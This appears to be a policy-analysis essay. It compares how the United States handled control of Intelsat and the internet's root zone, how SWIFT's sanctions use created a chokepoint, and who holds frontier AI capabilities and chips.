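The United States has twice been the dominant operator of a worldwide communications system and later given up its formal control. It lost its veto in the international satellite consortium in 1973, and in 2016 it gave up its final say over the master list of internet names. At the time, no other government could have taken either power away by force or by building a better system.

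### A satellite system that one country could have built alone

In February 1964 the United States was the only country that had built and launched communications satellites. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for talks with 22 European governments in Rome, expected Europe to need many years to launch a competitive system. The Soviet Union probably had the technology but had not taken up American invitations to talk. The paper said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" while the monopoly lasted, so it favored settling the terms early, whereas the first view would predict that a sole holder would wait.

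The Americans needed the other countries' permission to land the signal, their telephone traffic and their money. The station at the other end of an international call stood on foreign soil, and a government post office usually ran the telephone network behind it. Asher Ende, a former official of the American communications regulator, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Asher Ende* (1985) that "somebody at the other end has to do business with you". Without telephone traffic, the satellites would earn nothing. Snow's *Competition by Private Carriers in International Commercial Satellite Traffic* cites an estimate that satellites made up only about 10 per cent of the cost of the whole system. The rest was for ground stations and landlines, and each country paid for its own.

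The American side negotiated largely through the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Comsat wanted to deal with one country at a time, but in March 1964 the State Department's legal adviser, Chayes, reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that the Europeans insisted on negotiating as a group. They had also dismissed a plan to share the satellites with the American military as a "political non-starter".

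Governments signed an interim agreement that August, setting up the consortium that became Intelsat. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 countries with their shares of the cost, which were also their shares of the votes. Comsat had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The estimated cost was $200 million, so the 18 countries other than the United States were due to pay $78 million.

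Comsat could decide routine matters alone. Important ones, such as the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 points on top of the largest member's vote. The other members had 39 points in total, so nothing important could pass without Comsat, and Comsat needed some of their votes. If all 15 European members, with 30.5 points, refused, Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5, and Comsat would lose. But for the first global system, the agreement lowered the requirement to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock, so the United States could build its system over the objections of every European member if those three allies supported it.

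The agreement also protected Comsat's majority. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17 per cent, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion, so Comsat's 61 per cent could not fall below about 51.

Soviet negotiators, who had no communications satellite in service, objected to giving the United States majority control on the basis of telephone traffic, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The Europeans had less reason to complain about weighted votes as such. Slotten (2015), in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*, notes that Western Europe also gained from them and that Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model. The Europeans wanted a time limit on the arrangement. The 1964 agreement was provisional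 and required a conference on permanent terms, which were meant to be in force by January 1970.

The negotiations ran from 1969 to 1971, and the permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in February 1973. It kept each member's investment in line with its use of the system, but no longer tied voting power at the top of the organization to investment.

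| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member's vote | 61%, and never below about 51% | At most 40% |
| Passing an important decision | Comsat plus 12.5 points | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Blocking one | Comsat alone | A governor with 40% and any three others |
| Voice for small members | A committee seat for each 1.5% | One vote per state in an assembly |
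| Manager | Comsat | A director general, within six years |

If Comsat's use of the system entitled it to 52 per cent, the 12 points above the 40 per cent cap went equally to the other governors.

The United States accepted this while it was still far ahead. According to the European Space Agency, it still controlled the technology and dominated Intelsat at the start of the 1970s. It made the concession partly because of the promise to renegotiate and partly because it faced the prospect of rivals. Snow reports that competing systems had become commercially feasible by the late 1960s and that their legal status was the most disputed issue in the talks. Europe, Canada, Indonesia and the Arab states all had systems or plans.

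The United States kept Intelsat's members by sharing votes, but it did not give up everything that had made it dominant. In the early 1970s Intelsat still spent about 92 per cent of its money in the United States, while Americans supplied about 52 per cent of its capital. Rival satellites also needed rockets, and a 1965 presidential directive had told American agencies not to help other countries build competing systems. By 1971 Washington was willing to launch a European regional system only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved. These conditions were one reason Europe decided in 1973 to build a competing launcher, Ariane.

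### What the root zone is, and who could change it

Computers find each other by number, and people prefer names. The domain name system translates one into the other, and it works from the end of the name backwards. When someone types www.example.org, a computer at the internet provider, called a resolver, does the following:

1. It asks one of the root servers where to find the list of names ending in .org.
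2. It asks the .org servers where to find the records for example.org.
3. It asks the servers for example.org for the number of the machine called www.
4. It hands the number to the user's computer, and keeps the answers for a while so that it need not ask again.

The root zone is the file used in step 1. It lists fewer than 1,500 endings, such as .com, .org, .uk and .ru, and the addresses of the servers responsible for each. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers, which have 13 addresses and many hundreds of machines. All twelve publish the same file.

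Until 2016 a change to that file took three steps. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) checked the request, which might come from a country that wanted to move its servers. The US Commerce Department authorised it. Then Verisign, an American company, edited the file and sent it to the root servers.

On paper this gave Washington enormous power. If the Commerce Department had ordered Verisign to delete .ru, resolvers' cached copies of the entry would have expired within about two days, and every .ru website and email address would have stopped working for most of the world. In practice the department mostly checked that IANA had followed its procedures, and it is not known to have ever ordered a country's domain removed.

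The technology also limited the power. Resolvers don't have to query those servers, and anyone can copy the file. If the United States had deleted a country, providers elsewhere could have loaded the previous day's copy and carried on. The deletion would have done damage for some days, and many countries would then have stopped trusting the American list, so Washington could probably have used this power only once.

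### From Postel's test to an American contract

For most of the internet's early history, Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the list of names and numbers for the researchers who built the network. He worked under contracts with the Defense Department, and IANA was at first little more than a title for this work. From 1993 a company, Network Solutions (which Verisign later bought), registered names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. It also ran the main root server, whose file the other 12 copied.

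By the mid-1990s domain names were valuable, Network Solutions had a monopoly on selling those ending in .com, and engineers and governments were arguing about who had the right to create new endings. Postel backed a plan to add some under a new body based in Geneva. The Clinton administration disliked the plan and was about to publish its own.

On 28 January 1998 Postel wrote to the operators of eight of the 12 secondary servers, asking them to copy the file from his machine instead of Network Solutions'. All eight did. Since his file was identical, no user noticed. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser in charge of internet policy, told Postel to reverse the change. Postel did so within about a week and described the change as a test.

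The episode showed both sides that Postel, a respected engineer, could move most of the root with an email, because the operators trusted him and no law required them to copy from a particular machine. But he worked under government contracts, so the government could get it back with a phone call. Afterwards the Commerce Department tightened its hold, and from October 1998 Network Solutions needed the department's written approval for any change to the root.

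In a June 1998 policy statement known as the White Paper, the department had promised to hand over the management of names and numbers to a private non-profit corporation and to end the government's role by 30 September 2000 at the latest. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California in September 1998. Postel, who was expected to lead its technical work, died two weeks later. ICANN took over the IANA work under a contract with the Commerce Department, which kept its power of final approval.

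In 1998 the United States alone controlled internet naming, and the new rules bound everyone else. ICANN had to answer to the US Commerce Department, which answered to no one abroad.

### Sixteen years past the deadline

The year 2000 passed and the department renewed its agreements. In June 2005 it announced that the United States would keep its "historic role" in authorising changes, with no end date, which seemed to end the 1998 promise to hand over control.

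The clearest case of American interference came that summer. ICANN's board had agreed in June to negotiate with a company that wanted to run .xxx, a domain ending for pornography. Conservative groups organised a letter campaign, and in August a senior Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay. Other governments also had doubts. ICANN rejected the application in 2007, but three years later an independent review panel found, by two votes to one, that ICANN had not applied its own policies fairly. The board approved .xxx in March 2011, although governments had made clear that they did not support it, and the Commerce Department let the entry into the root. Washington had influenced the decision by writing a letter, as any government could have, and it did not use its veto when it had the chance. But as European officials said, its letter carried more weight than most because it held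 ICANN's contract.

Other governments had been demanding a change for years by then. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. In September 2005 the European Union unexpectedly proposed a new role for governments, which left the United States nearly alone. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to the British government, which then chaired the EU's meetings, asking it to reconsider. The summit left ICANN in place. It created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that can discuss any issue but has no power to make decisions, and declared that no country should be involved in decisions about another country's domain ending.

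In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telephones and radio, met in Dubai to revise an old treaty. Russia and several Arab states had drafted proposals giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers. They dropped the most far-reaching proposals, but the final text still touched on the internet, and the conference split. Eighty-nine states signed the treaty, while 55, including the United States and most of Europe, did not.

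In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed how extensively the United States was spying on internet traffic. This damaged the claim that America was a neutral caretaker of the root, even though the spying had nothing to do with the root. In October the heads of ICANN and the main engineering bodies met in Montevideo and called for faster "globalization" of ICANN and of the IANA work. Brazil, whose president had been a target of the spying, announced a conference on internet governance for the following April.

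On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department said it would give up its role. It asked ICANN to organise a proposal that had broad support and met four principles, including keeping the naming system secure and stable and keeping the internet open. It also said it would not accept a plan to replace the department with a government-led or intergovernmental body.

Engineers, companies, civil groups and officials took two years to write the plan. It moved the IANA work to a subsidiary of ICANN and let the groups that make up ICANN's community dismiss its directors and reject its budget. Governments as a body kept a mainly advisory role. Republicans in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, objected, and budget riders barred the department from spending money on the transfer until the end of September 2016. On 28 September, Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued, arguing among other things that the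 administration was giving away federal property without Congress's consent. Congress's auditors had concluded that the root zone was probably not federal property. A federal judge in Texas refused to stop the transfer on 30 September, and the contract expired at midnight.

### Why the United States let go

The 1998 promise explains why control went to a private corporation rather than a UN agency, but it does not explain the timing. In 2005 the US government declared that it would keep its role indefinitely, which it would not have done if it had felt bound by the promise.

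The power had little practical value, which explains why giving it up was acceptable. That doesn't explain the timing either, because the power was as hard to use in 2005 as in 2014.

Pressure from engineers and companies did change. In 2005 most of the technical community defended the existing arrangement against the UN, but by October 2013 its leaders were publicly asking for the American role to end. In 2016 Google, Facebook, Amazon and others urged Congress not to block the transfer, because they earn their money from a single worldwide network.

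The fear of losing that single network fits the dates best. The Dubai vote had shown that 89 states, including Brazil, were willing to give governments more say, and the Snowden disclosures threatened to win over democracies that had refused to sign, such as Germany. Lawrence Strickling, who ran the transfer at the Commerce Department, told Congress that keeping the contract helped those who wanted governments in charge. The 2014 refusal to accept a government-led successor also supports this explanation, because if the United States had only wanted to be rid of a chore, it would not have cared who took it on. Its behavior was much like that of Ikenberry's leader, which limits itself so that others will stay.

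The threat of a rival root had some basis, because such roots already existed. Companies had sold names in private roots since the 1990s, with few buyers. In 2002 a group of European engineers began running a duplicate of the official root in case the United States misused the original. In 2006 China was resolving, within its borders, some Chinese-character endings that the official root did not contain. A 2019 Russian law provides for a national naming system.

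Copying the list is easy, but users lose a lot if it splits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching everyone on the internet is worth 100 to each user. A group of countries with 20 per cent of the users sets up its own list, and the two lists drift apart until neither side can reach the other. Each user in the group is left with 20. If the group stays, its users keep 100 unless Washington cuts them off, which would leave them with nothing. Leaving makes sense only if they think the chance of a cut-off is above 80 per cent. For a group with 60 per cent of users, the threshold is 40 per cent. No single country had close to that share of users, and the Dubai signatories together were too divided to build anything. Washington was therefore probably guarding more against a slow drift into national systems and a takeover by vote than against an imminent rival. Officials' records from late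 2013, when they decided, would show which of these worried them.

For the same reason, the case is a poor guide to dangerous technologies. The United States gave up its veto and thereby helped to keep what it valued, a harmless list that everyone uses. But a state that gives up a weapon, or its lead in one, loses some of what it valued. Vermeer similarly suggests that internet-style governance may suit AI that poses minimal risks and that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that could do broad harm.

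### What Washington kept, and the case against the handover

ICANN is still a California corporation, subject to American courts and officials. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged it to reject the sale of the company that runs .org to a private equity firm, and ICANN rejected the sale two weeks later. It must also follow American sanctions, so it may need a Treasury licence to sign a contract with a firm in a sanctioned country.

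The Commerce Department also kept its agreement with Verisign, which runs .com and edits the root. Verisign now does the editing under a contract with ICANN, but the department's agreement still limits what Verisign may charge for .com, and in 2024 the two sides let the agreement continue to 2030. Because Verisign is in Virginia, an American court order is enough to take over any of the more than 150 million .com addresses. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 web addresses used by an Iranian broadcasting group, including Press TV's .com address, but Press TV kept publishing at its Iranian address.

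That contrast shows roughly how far American power over domain names extends. A few weeks before the handover, an American appeals court refused to let victims of Iranian-sponsored attacks take .ir itself as compensation, partly because of the harm to its other users. The American government had sided with ICANN. American leverage over payment messages, which pass through a bank-owned network, has proved far more useful.

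Opponents of the handover thought the United States was giving away leverage for nothing. Cruz compared it to President Carter's transfer of the Panama Canal. Opponents also argued that authoritarian governments might gradually capture ICANN and use it to censor speech, that the First Amendment, which bound the Commerce Department, would not bind a private corporation, and that nobody could undo the decision if it went wrong.

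They were right that Washington got no concession in return. Russia and China promised nothing, and in February 2022 they were still jointly calling for equal rights for all states in governing the internet and a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union. But the United States could hardly use the power it gave up, so it is hard to see what anyone would have offered for it. If Washington did benefit, it was because governments in the middle, such as Brazil, had less to complain about afterwards.

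The feared capture of ICANN has not happened so far. Governments remain advisers there, and ICANN has not removed any domain ending at a government's request. In June 2018, the Commerce Department under President Trump asked the public whether it should unwind the handover, but it then took no step to do so.

### Since the handover

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru and the other Russian domain endings and to shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, said that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain and that it had to stay neutral to be trusted. ICANN did not control most of the root servers anyway, because other organisations run them.

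Six years earlier, the US government would have had to decide on the same request. If it had agreed, many countries would have started preparing copies of the naming system, and if it had refused, it would have been publicly protecting Russia's internet in the first week of the war. Giving up the power spared Washington that choice, a benefit neither side had emphasized in 2016.

ICANN's authority also has limits, as a long dispute over internet addresses in Africa shows. AFRINIC, the regional body in Mauritius that hands out the addresses, accused a company of misusing several million of them. The lawsuits that followed left AFRINIC without a working board for about three years, until members elected a new one in September 2025. ICANN could write letters and intervene in court, but a Mauritian judge and a court-appointed receiver were in charge of AFRINIC.

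The UN's 20-year review of the Geneva and Tunis summits ended in December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted its conclusions by consensus. The Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent part of the UN and again endorsed a role for companies, engineers and civil groups alongside governments, but it did not change who controls the root zone. Governments that in 2003 wanted the UN to run internet naming can keep arguing for it at the forum, which can still only discuss.

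## Can users govern a network they all depend on? SWIFT

SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) carries messages between banks but holds no money. When a company in Lagos pays a supplier in Osaka, its bank sends a SWIFT message that tells another bank which accounts to debit and credit. The money then moves through accounts that the banks keep with one another or with a central bank. A bank cut off from SWIFT therefore still has its money but loses its usual way of sending instructions for moving it.

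The banks that use SWIFT own it. In the earlier cases, one country had a monopoly because it was ahead of everyone else, but SWIFT became a monopoly because so many banks joined. User ownership has not stopped governments from shutting whole groups of banks out of the network. ICANN has refused to do the same to a country's internet domain.

### Why 239 banks built one network

Before SWIFT, banks sent payment instructions by telex, a network of linked teleprinters. Telex messages had no fixed format, so a clerk had to read and retype each one. Clerks also used secret tables to calculate by hand a number proving that a message was genuine. Each pair of banks needed its own arrangement, and 239 banks form 28,441 possible pairs. On a shared network, each bank needs one secure connection and one message format.

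Such a network tends towards a single provider. A bank choosing between two networks does best to join the one its partners already use, and its joining makes that network more attractive to the next bank. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) add that even a rival with a better product has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

*Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012) traces SWIFT to a project that a consortium of six banks began in the late 1960s. By 1971, 68 banks in 11 countries were paying for feasibility studies. One of them, First National City Bank of New York (now Citibank), was also developing its own message format, MARTI, which it hoped others would adopt. The paper describes SWIFT as a European initiative to stop any one bank's standard from becoming dominant.

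In May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative under Belgian law. They chose Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. City Bank told the banks it dealt with abroad that after March 1975 it would return any instruction that was not in the format of its own network, MARTI. Many refused to use the format and turned to SWIFT, which carried its first message in 1977. City Bank closed MARTI that year.

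SWIFT's agreement among 239 parties can still fit the view that small groups agree more easily, because a small core of banks could make the network worthwhile by itself. A former Citigroup executive told Scott and Zachariadis that the 20 largest international banks did about 60 per cent of their business with one another. Free-riding was not a problem either, because a bank had to join the network to benefit from it.

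SWIFT's founders wanted a closed society of banks that would make fewer errors, and did not set out to build a monopoly. Scott and Zachariadis find no sign that the founders foresaw how each new member would draw in others. SWIFT carried about 52,000 messages a day in 1977. In 2024 it carried about 53 million a day between more than 11,000 institutions.

### What the owners decide

A bank's shares in SWIFT depend on how much it uses the network, and SWIFT reallocates them every three years. The shareholders elect 25 directors. The six countries with the most shares nominate two each, the next ten nominate one each, and all the others together nominate three. Sixteen countries therefore fill 22 of the 25 seats.

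On ordinary business, governance by users has worked well for SWIFT's owners. The average price of a message, after rebates, fell from 26 US cents in 2001 to 4 cents in 2012. Non-owners had a harder time getting access. The banks voted for years to keep fund managers off the network and let them in only in 1992. SWIFT also turned away the French post office, La Poste, saying it was not a regular bank. In 1997 the European Commission treated SWIFT as a monopoly, and SWIFT agreed to admit any institution that met the standards for joining national payment systems.

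SWIFT is neither a bank nor a payment system, so no bank supervisor licenses it. According to Financial Forum, a Belgian finance association, the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up joint oversight in 1997 because so many payment systems depended on SWIFT. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight. SWIFT says that the overseers rely mainly on "moral suasion", meaning recommendations and persuasion, and that their oversight does not certify or approve the company.

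In 2016 thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's own SWIFT connection to steal $81 million, without breaking into SWIFT's core network. The IMF (2018) later advised Belgium to consider giving its central bank regulatory powers over SWIFT as well. The IMF also wanted more countries in the Oversight Forum, a wider group of central banks with which the G10 shares information. SWIFT lists the central banks of China and Russia as members of the forum. Russia's membership did not protect its banks in 2022, because the forum has no say over sanctions.

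### The American subpoenas

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury sent SWIFT subpoenas, legally binding orders to hand over records. SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a second copy of its data in Virginia. It did negotiate that the Treasury could search the data only for terrorism investigations and that auditors would check the searches. The programme was secret until *The New York Times* and other newspapers disclosed it in June 2006.

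American law had required SWIFT to hand over data that European law protected. The central banks overseeing SWIFT had known about the transfers since 2002 but considered them outside their remit. Three days after the disclosure, the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) explained that the purpose of oversight was financial stability. Belgium's privacy commission concluded that September that SWIFT had not fully complied with European data protection law, though it took a more favourable view in 2008.

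In 2007 the Treasury gave the European Union written assurances about how it used the data, and agreed to a review by an "eminent European person", a role the French judge Jean-Louis Bruguière took on in March 2008. SWIFT, meanwhile, began to reorganise its computers so that messages within Europe would stay there. When it finished, around the start of 2010, the Treasury could no longer legally demand those records and needed Europe's consent to get them.

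European governments signed an interim deal on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. In February 2010 the Parliament rejected the deal, although Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had lobbied for it. A revised agreement took effect that August. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request, and an EU representative in Washington monitors the searches. The Treasury may not mine the data for patterns.

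This episode fits the view that a holder accepts limits once another party has something to trade. For eight years the United States had the data to itself, and the limits it accepted were assurances it could have withdrawn. It signed a binding agreement once Europe could withhold the records. But the Treasury had offered the 2007 assurances while it still had the Virginia copy, so embarrassment also influenced it. The new limits were not very strict either. In 2011 Europol's data protection inspectors complained that Europol had approved requests too vague to check properly. The Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, but the European Commission left it in force.

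The banks that owned SWIFT had little part in any of this. Their influence was mostly indirect, through SWIFT's decision to move the data.

### Three disconnections

| Date | Banks cut off | Legal route | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Iranian banks under EU sanctions | EU law forbade SWIFT to serve them | In favour, under American pressure |
| November 2018 | Several Iranian banks, including the central bank | No European order, only the threat of American sanctions | Opposed |
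| March 2022 | Seven Russian banks, then three from Belarus | EU law forbade SWIFT to serve them | In favour, together with the United States and others |

The first disconnection began with a private campaign. In January 2012 an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused SWIFT of helping Iran pay for its nuclear programme. Three days later a US Senate committee backed a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU banned messaging services for the listed banks. SWIFT's chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented". The other owners lost almost nothing, since Iranian institutions accounted for fewer than one in a thousand messages. The banks began to return in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work.

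In May 2018 President Trump left that nuclear agreement. The EU stayed in and forbade European companies to obey the renewed American sanctions. SWIFT nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks that November, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. That explanation let it meet the American demand without admitting to breaking European law. It had good reason to comply, because the United States could have punished the company, its directors and the banks they worked for, all of which needed access to dollars.

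The EU's 2022 rules took effect within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, until June and Gazprombank for longer, because European countries were still paying for Russian oil and gas. Financial Forum (2023) reports that over the year messages sent to Russia fell by 55 per cent and messages from Russia by 60 per cent. Some of that came from the wider drop in trade. In July 2025 the EU replaced its messaging bans with a ban on nearly all transactions with the listed banks, 45 of them by then, which suggests that losing SWIFT had not been enough to stop a bank from making payments.

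### Seeing through a network and shutting others out

Farrell and Newman gave this kind of power its usual name, "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it. Traffic gathers at a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. The government can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The American subpoenas illustrate the panopticon effect, and the disconnections illustrate the chokepoint effect.

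Farrell and Newman argue that authority over a hub is not enough, because a government also needs laws and agencies that can use it. The EU had SWIFT on its territory but acted against Iran only under American pressure. The United States spied extensively through the internet's main companies, which were on its territory, but mostly refrained from cutting countries off, partly because it had few legal means to do so and partly because it wanted an open internet. Farrell and Newman also set out limits to their theory. The world oil market has no central hub to seize, and a country that trades little has less to lose.

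Farrell and Newman argue that networks like SWIFT have become more centralised as they have grown, which nobody disputes for the period up to 2019. They were writing against an older view, which they attribute to the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence runs both ways, networks have several hubs, and lopsided networks even out over time as others fill the gaps. It is harder to say whether centralisation continues once governments start using the hubs as weapons, and Farrell and Newman are careful about that question.

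Their explanation does not easily fit the 2018 disconnection. The hub was in Belgium and the EU objected, but the United States got its way because SWIFT was exposed to American penalties and, above all, because banks needed dollars, which move through a different network. Farrell and Newman do treat dollar payments as another hub of the same kind. Still, a new messaging system may not free a country from American pressure if its banks continue to need dollars.

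Disconnecting banks from a network can cause economic harm, which is well established, but the evidence that it changes what governments do is weaker. Iran negotiated after its banks were disconnected in 2012, and its foreign minister made the lifting of sanctions a condition of any deal, but the country had lost much of its oil trade at the same time. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine years after its largest banks lost access.

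### The rival networks

Western governments first discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, that year. It works much like SWIFT, and most of its users are Russian. By the start of 2024 it had 159 foreign participants in 20 countries. The EU then banned European banks outside Russia from connecting to it, and in November 2024 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could expose them to sanctions. These threats protect SWIFT's position, but they also give other governments another reason to want an alternative.

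China's system, CIPS, opened in 2015. It settles payments in yuan, so it moves money as well as messages. In 2024 it handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion), 43 per cent more than the year before. By late 2025 it had about 1,700 participants, most of which reached it through another bank.

The total can overstate how far CIPS rivals SWIFT. CIPS handled about 8.2 million payments in 2024, and SWIFT carries that many messages in under four hours. This comparison overstates SWIFT's lead somewhat, since nearly half of its messages concern securities and one payment can need several messages. But many CIPS payments also involve a SWIFT message, about 80 per cent by a common estimate in 2022, and for those payments CIPS is more SWIFT's customer than its rival.

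Other routes have had mixed results:

- Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.
- mBridge links the digital currencies of several central banks, including those of China, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. By November 2025 it had processed about $55 billion in total, 95 per cent of it in digital yuan. The Bank for International Settlements, which had helped to build it, left the project in 2024.
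- A7A5, a cryptocurrency tied to the rouble, appeared in early 2025 and carried tens of billions of dollars in transactions that year. The EU imposed sanctions on it in October.
- In January 2026 India's central bank proposed linking the digital currencies of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

SWIFT has responded too, announcing in September 2025 that it would work with more than 30 banks to build a shared ledger based on the same kind of technology as cryptocurrencies.

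INSTEX is the most discouraging of these for anyone hoping to escape American pressure. Farrell and Newman, following an argument Drezner made in 2015, thought the United States was most likely to lose its position if its allies defected, because only they control other hubs or could build them. Three of the largest allies tried with INSTEX, on an issue where they openly disagreed with Washington, but their banks and companies would not risk their American business.

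### Does use as a weapon wear the monopoly away?

A bank can join a second network without leaving SWIFT, whereas two separate lists at the internet's root would have cut users off from each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing SWIFT would cost a bank 100 and that a backup costs 1 a year to maintain. If the backup reaches a fifth of the bank's partners, it would save 20 in an emergency, so it is worth having if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 5 per cent. If it reaches three-fifths of them, the threshold falls to about 1.7 per cent. Each disconnection makes other banks think a cut-off more likely, and each bank that joins the backup makes it more useful to the next.

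A bank that connects to an alternative network as insurance will probably go on using SWIFT until it has to stop, because SWIFT is still cheaper and reaches more banks. For now, SWIFT is more likely to keep its business while the threat of disconnection loses some of its force. The yuan's share of payments by value on SWIFT was only about 3 per cent in 2025, against nearly half for the dollar. But that figure leaves out payments that have already moved elsewhere, including those for much of the trade between Russia and China.

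SWIFT could also be losing its share of cross-border payment messages even as its traffic rises. If cross-border payments grew by 8 per cent a year and SWIFT's traffic grew by 6 per cent, a 90 per cent share would fall to about 75 per cent in ten years, although its traffic would have risen by nearly 80 per cent.

Better evidence would come from pairs of countries that are not under sanctions, such as China and the United Arab Emirates. If SWIFT messages between them fell behind their trade after 2018 or 2022, and fell further behind than between countries with little reason to fear a cut-off, the use of SWIFT as a weapon would be the natural explanation. SWIFT has the records to check this but publishes mostly totals and currency shares. The proportion of CIPS payments that need a SWIFT message would also help, and a fall from 80 per cent to half would be a serious sign of erosion. The number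 of banks connected to CIPS or SPFS is much weaker evidence, because a bank can keep a connection for emergencies and hardly ever use it.

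## Who holds frontier AI and what has been agreed so far

No single party holds frontier AI the way the United States alone held the atomic bomb in 1946. The number of holders depends on whether one counts the companies with the strongest models, the states where they operate, the firms that supply their chips, or the developers who give away models some months behind the best. Governments and companies have made many announcements since September 2026, but very few of them limit what anyone may build.

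### Four ways to count the holders

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models in early December. A looser count would add Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Either number is small enough for a near-monopoly if nobody else can catch up soon.

One or two states hold frontier AI. All three leading companies are American, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Epoch AI, a research group, lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Most of the developers just behind them are in China, and Gul describes a changing group of dozens. Europe is further behind. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about 12 points below the American leader of the time on Epoch's index of capabilities.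 For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly eight points apart.

The chip supply is even more concentrated, and much of it is outside the United States and China. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for training. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones, for Nvidia and most of its rivals. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make almost all of the fast memory used with these chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own designer, Huawei, and manufacturer, SMIC, but it cannot buy ASML's best machines.

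The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the limits several times. Japan and the Netherlands also restrict sales of some chipmaking machines, under an unpublished understanding the three governments reached in 2023. The effect is visible in spending on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have nevertheless obtained restricted Nvidia chips.

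The fourth group publishes open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, run and modify. Nobody can count the people able to run such a model, and no government can recall it once it is published. Most of the leading ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though less capable than the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). An investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

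| What one counts | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the strongest public models | 3, or 5 on a looser count | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google; then Meta and xAI |
| States that host developers at or near the frontier | 2 | United States, China |
| Firms at the narrowest points of the chip supply | About 6 | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, three memory makers |
| Leading developers of open-weight models | 4 or more | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai |

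### How long the American lead is

Epoch measures the American lead over China in months. It combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model released by then and calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. On this measure, the gap has ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven.

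Those data stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, so a single measurement depends heavily on its date.

Estimates of the gap from 2026 fall both above and below seven months. Epoch AI's newer series compares open-weight models with closed ones from any country, and the average gap has been four months since January. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked only at hacking skills, found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. American government testers (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine sets of tests in five fields. Two of those sets had questions that were not public, which may explain part of the difference,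 since developers can train on public tests.

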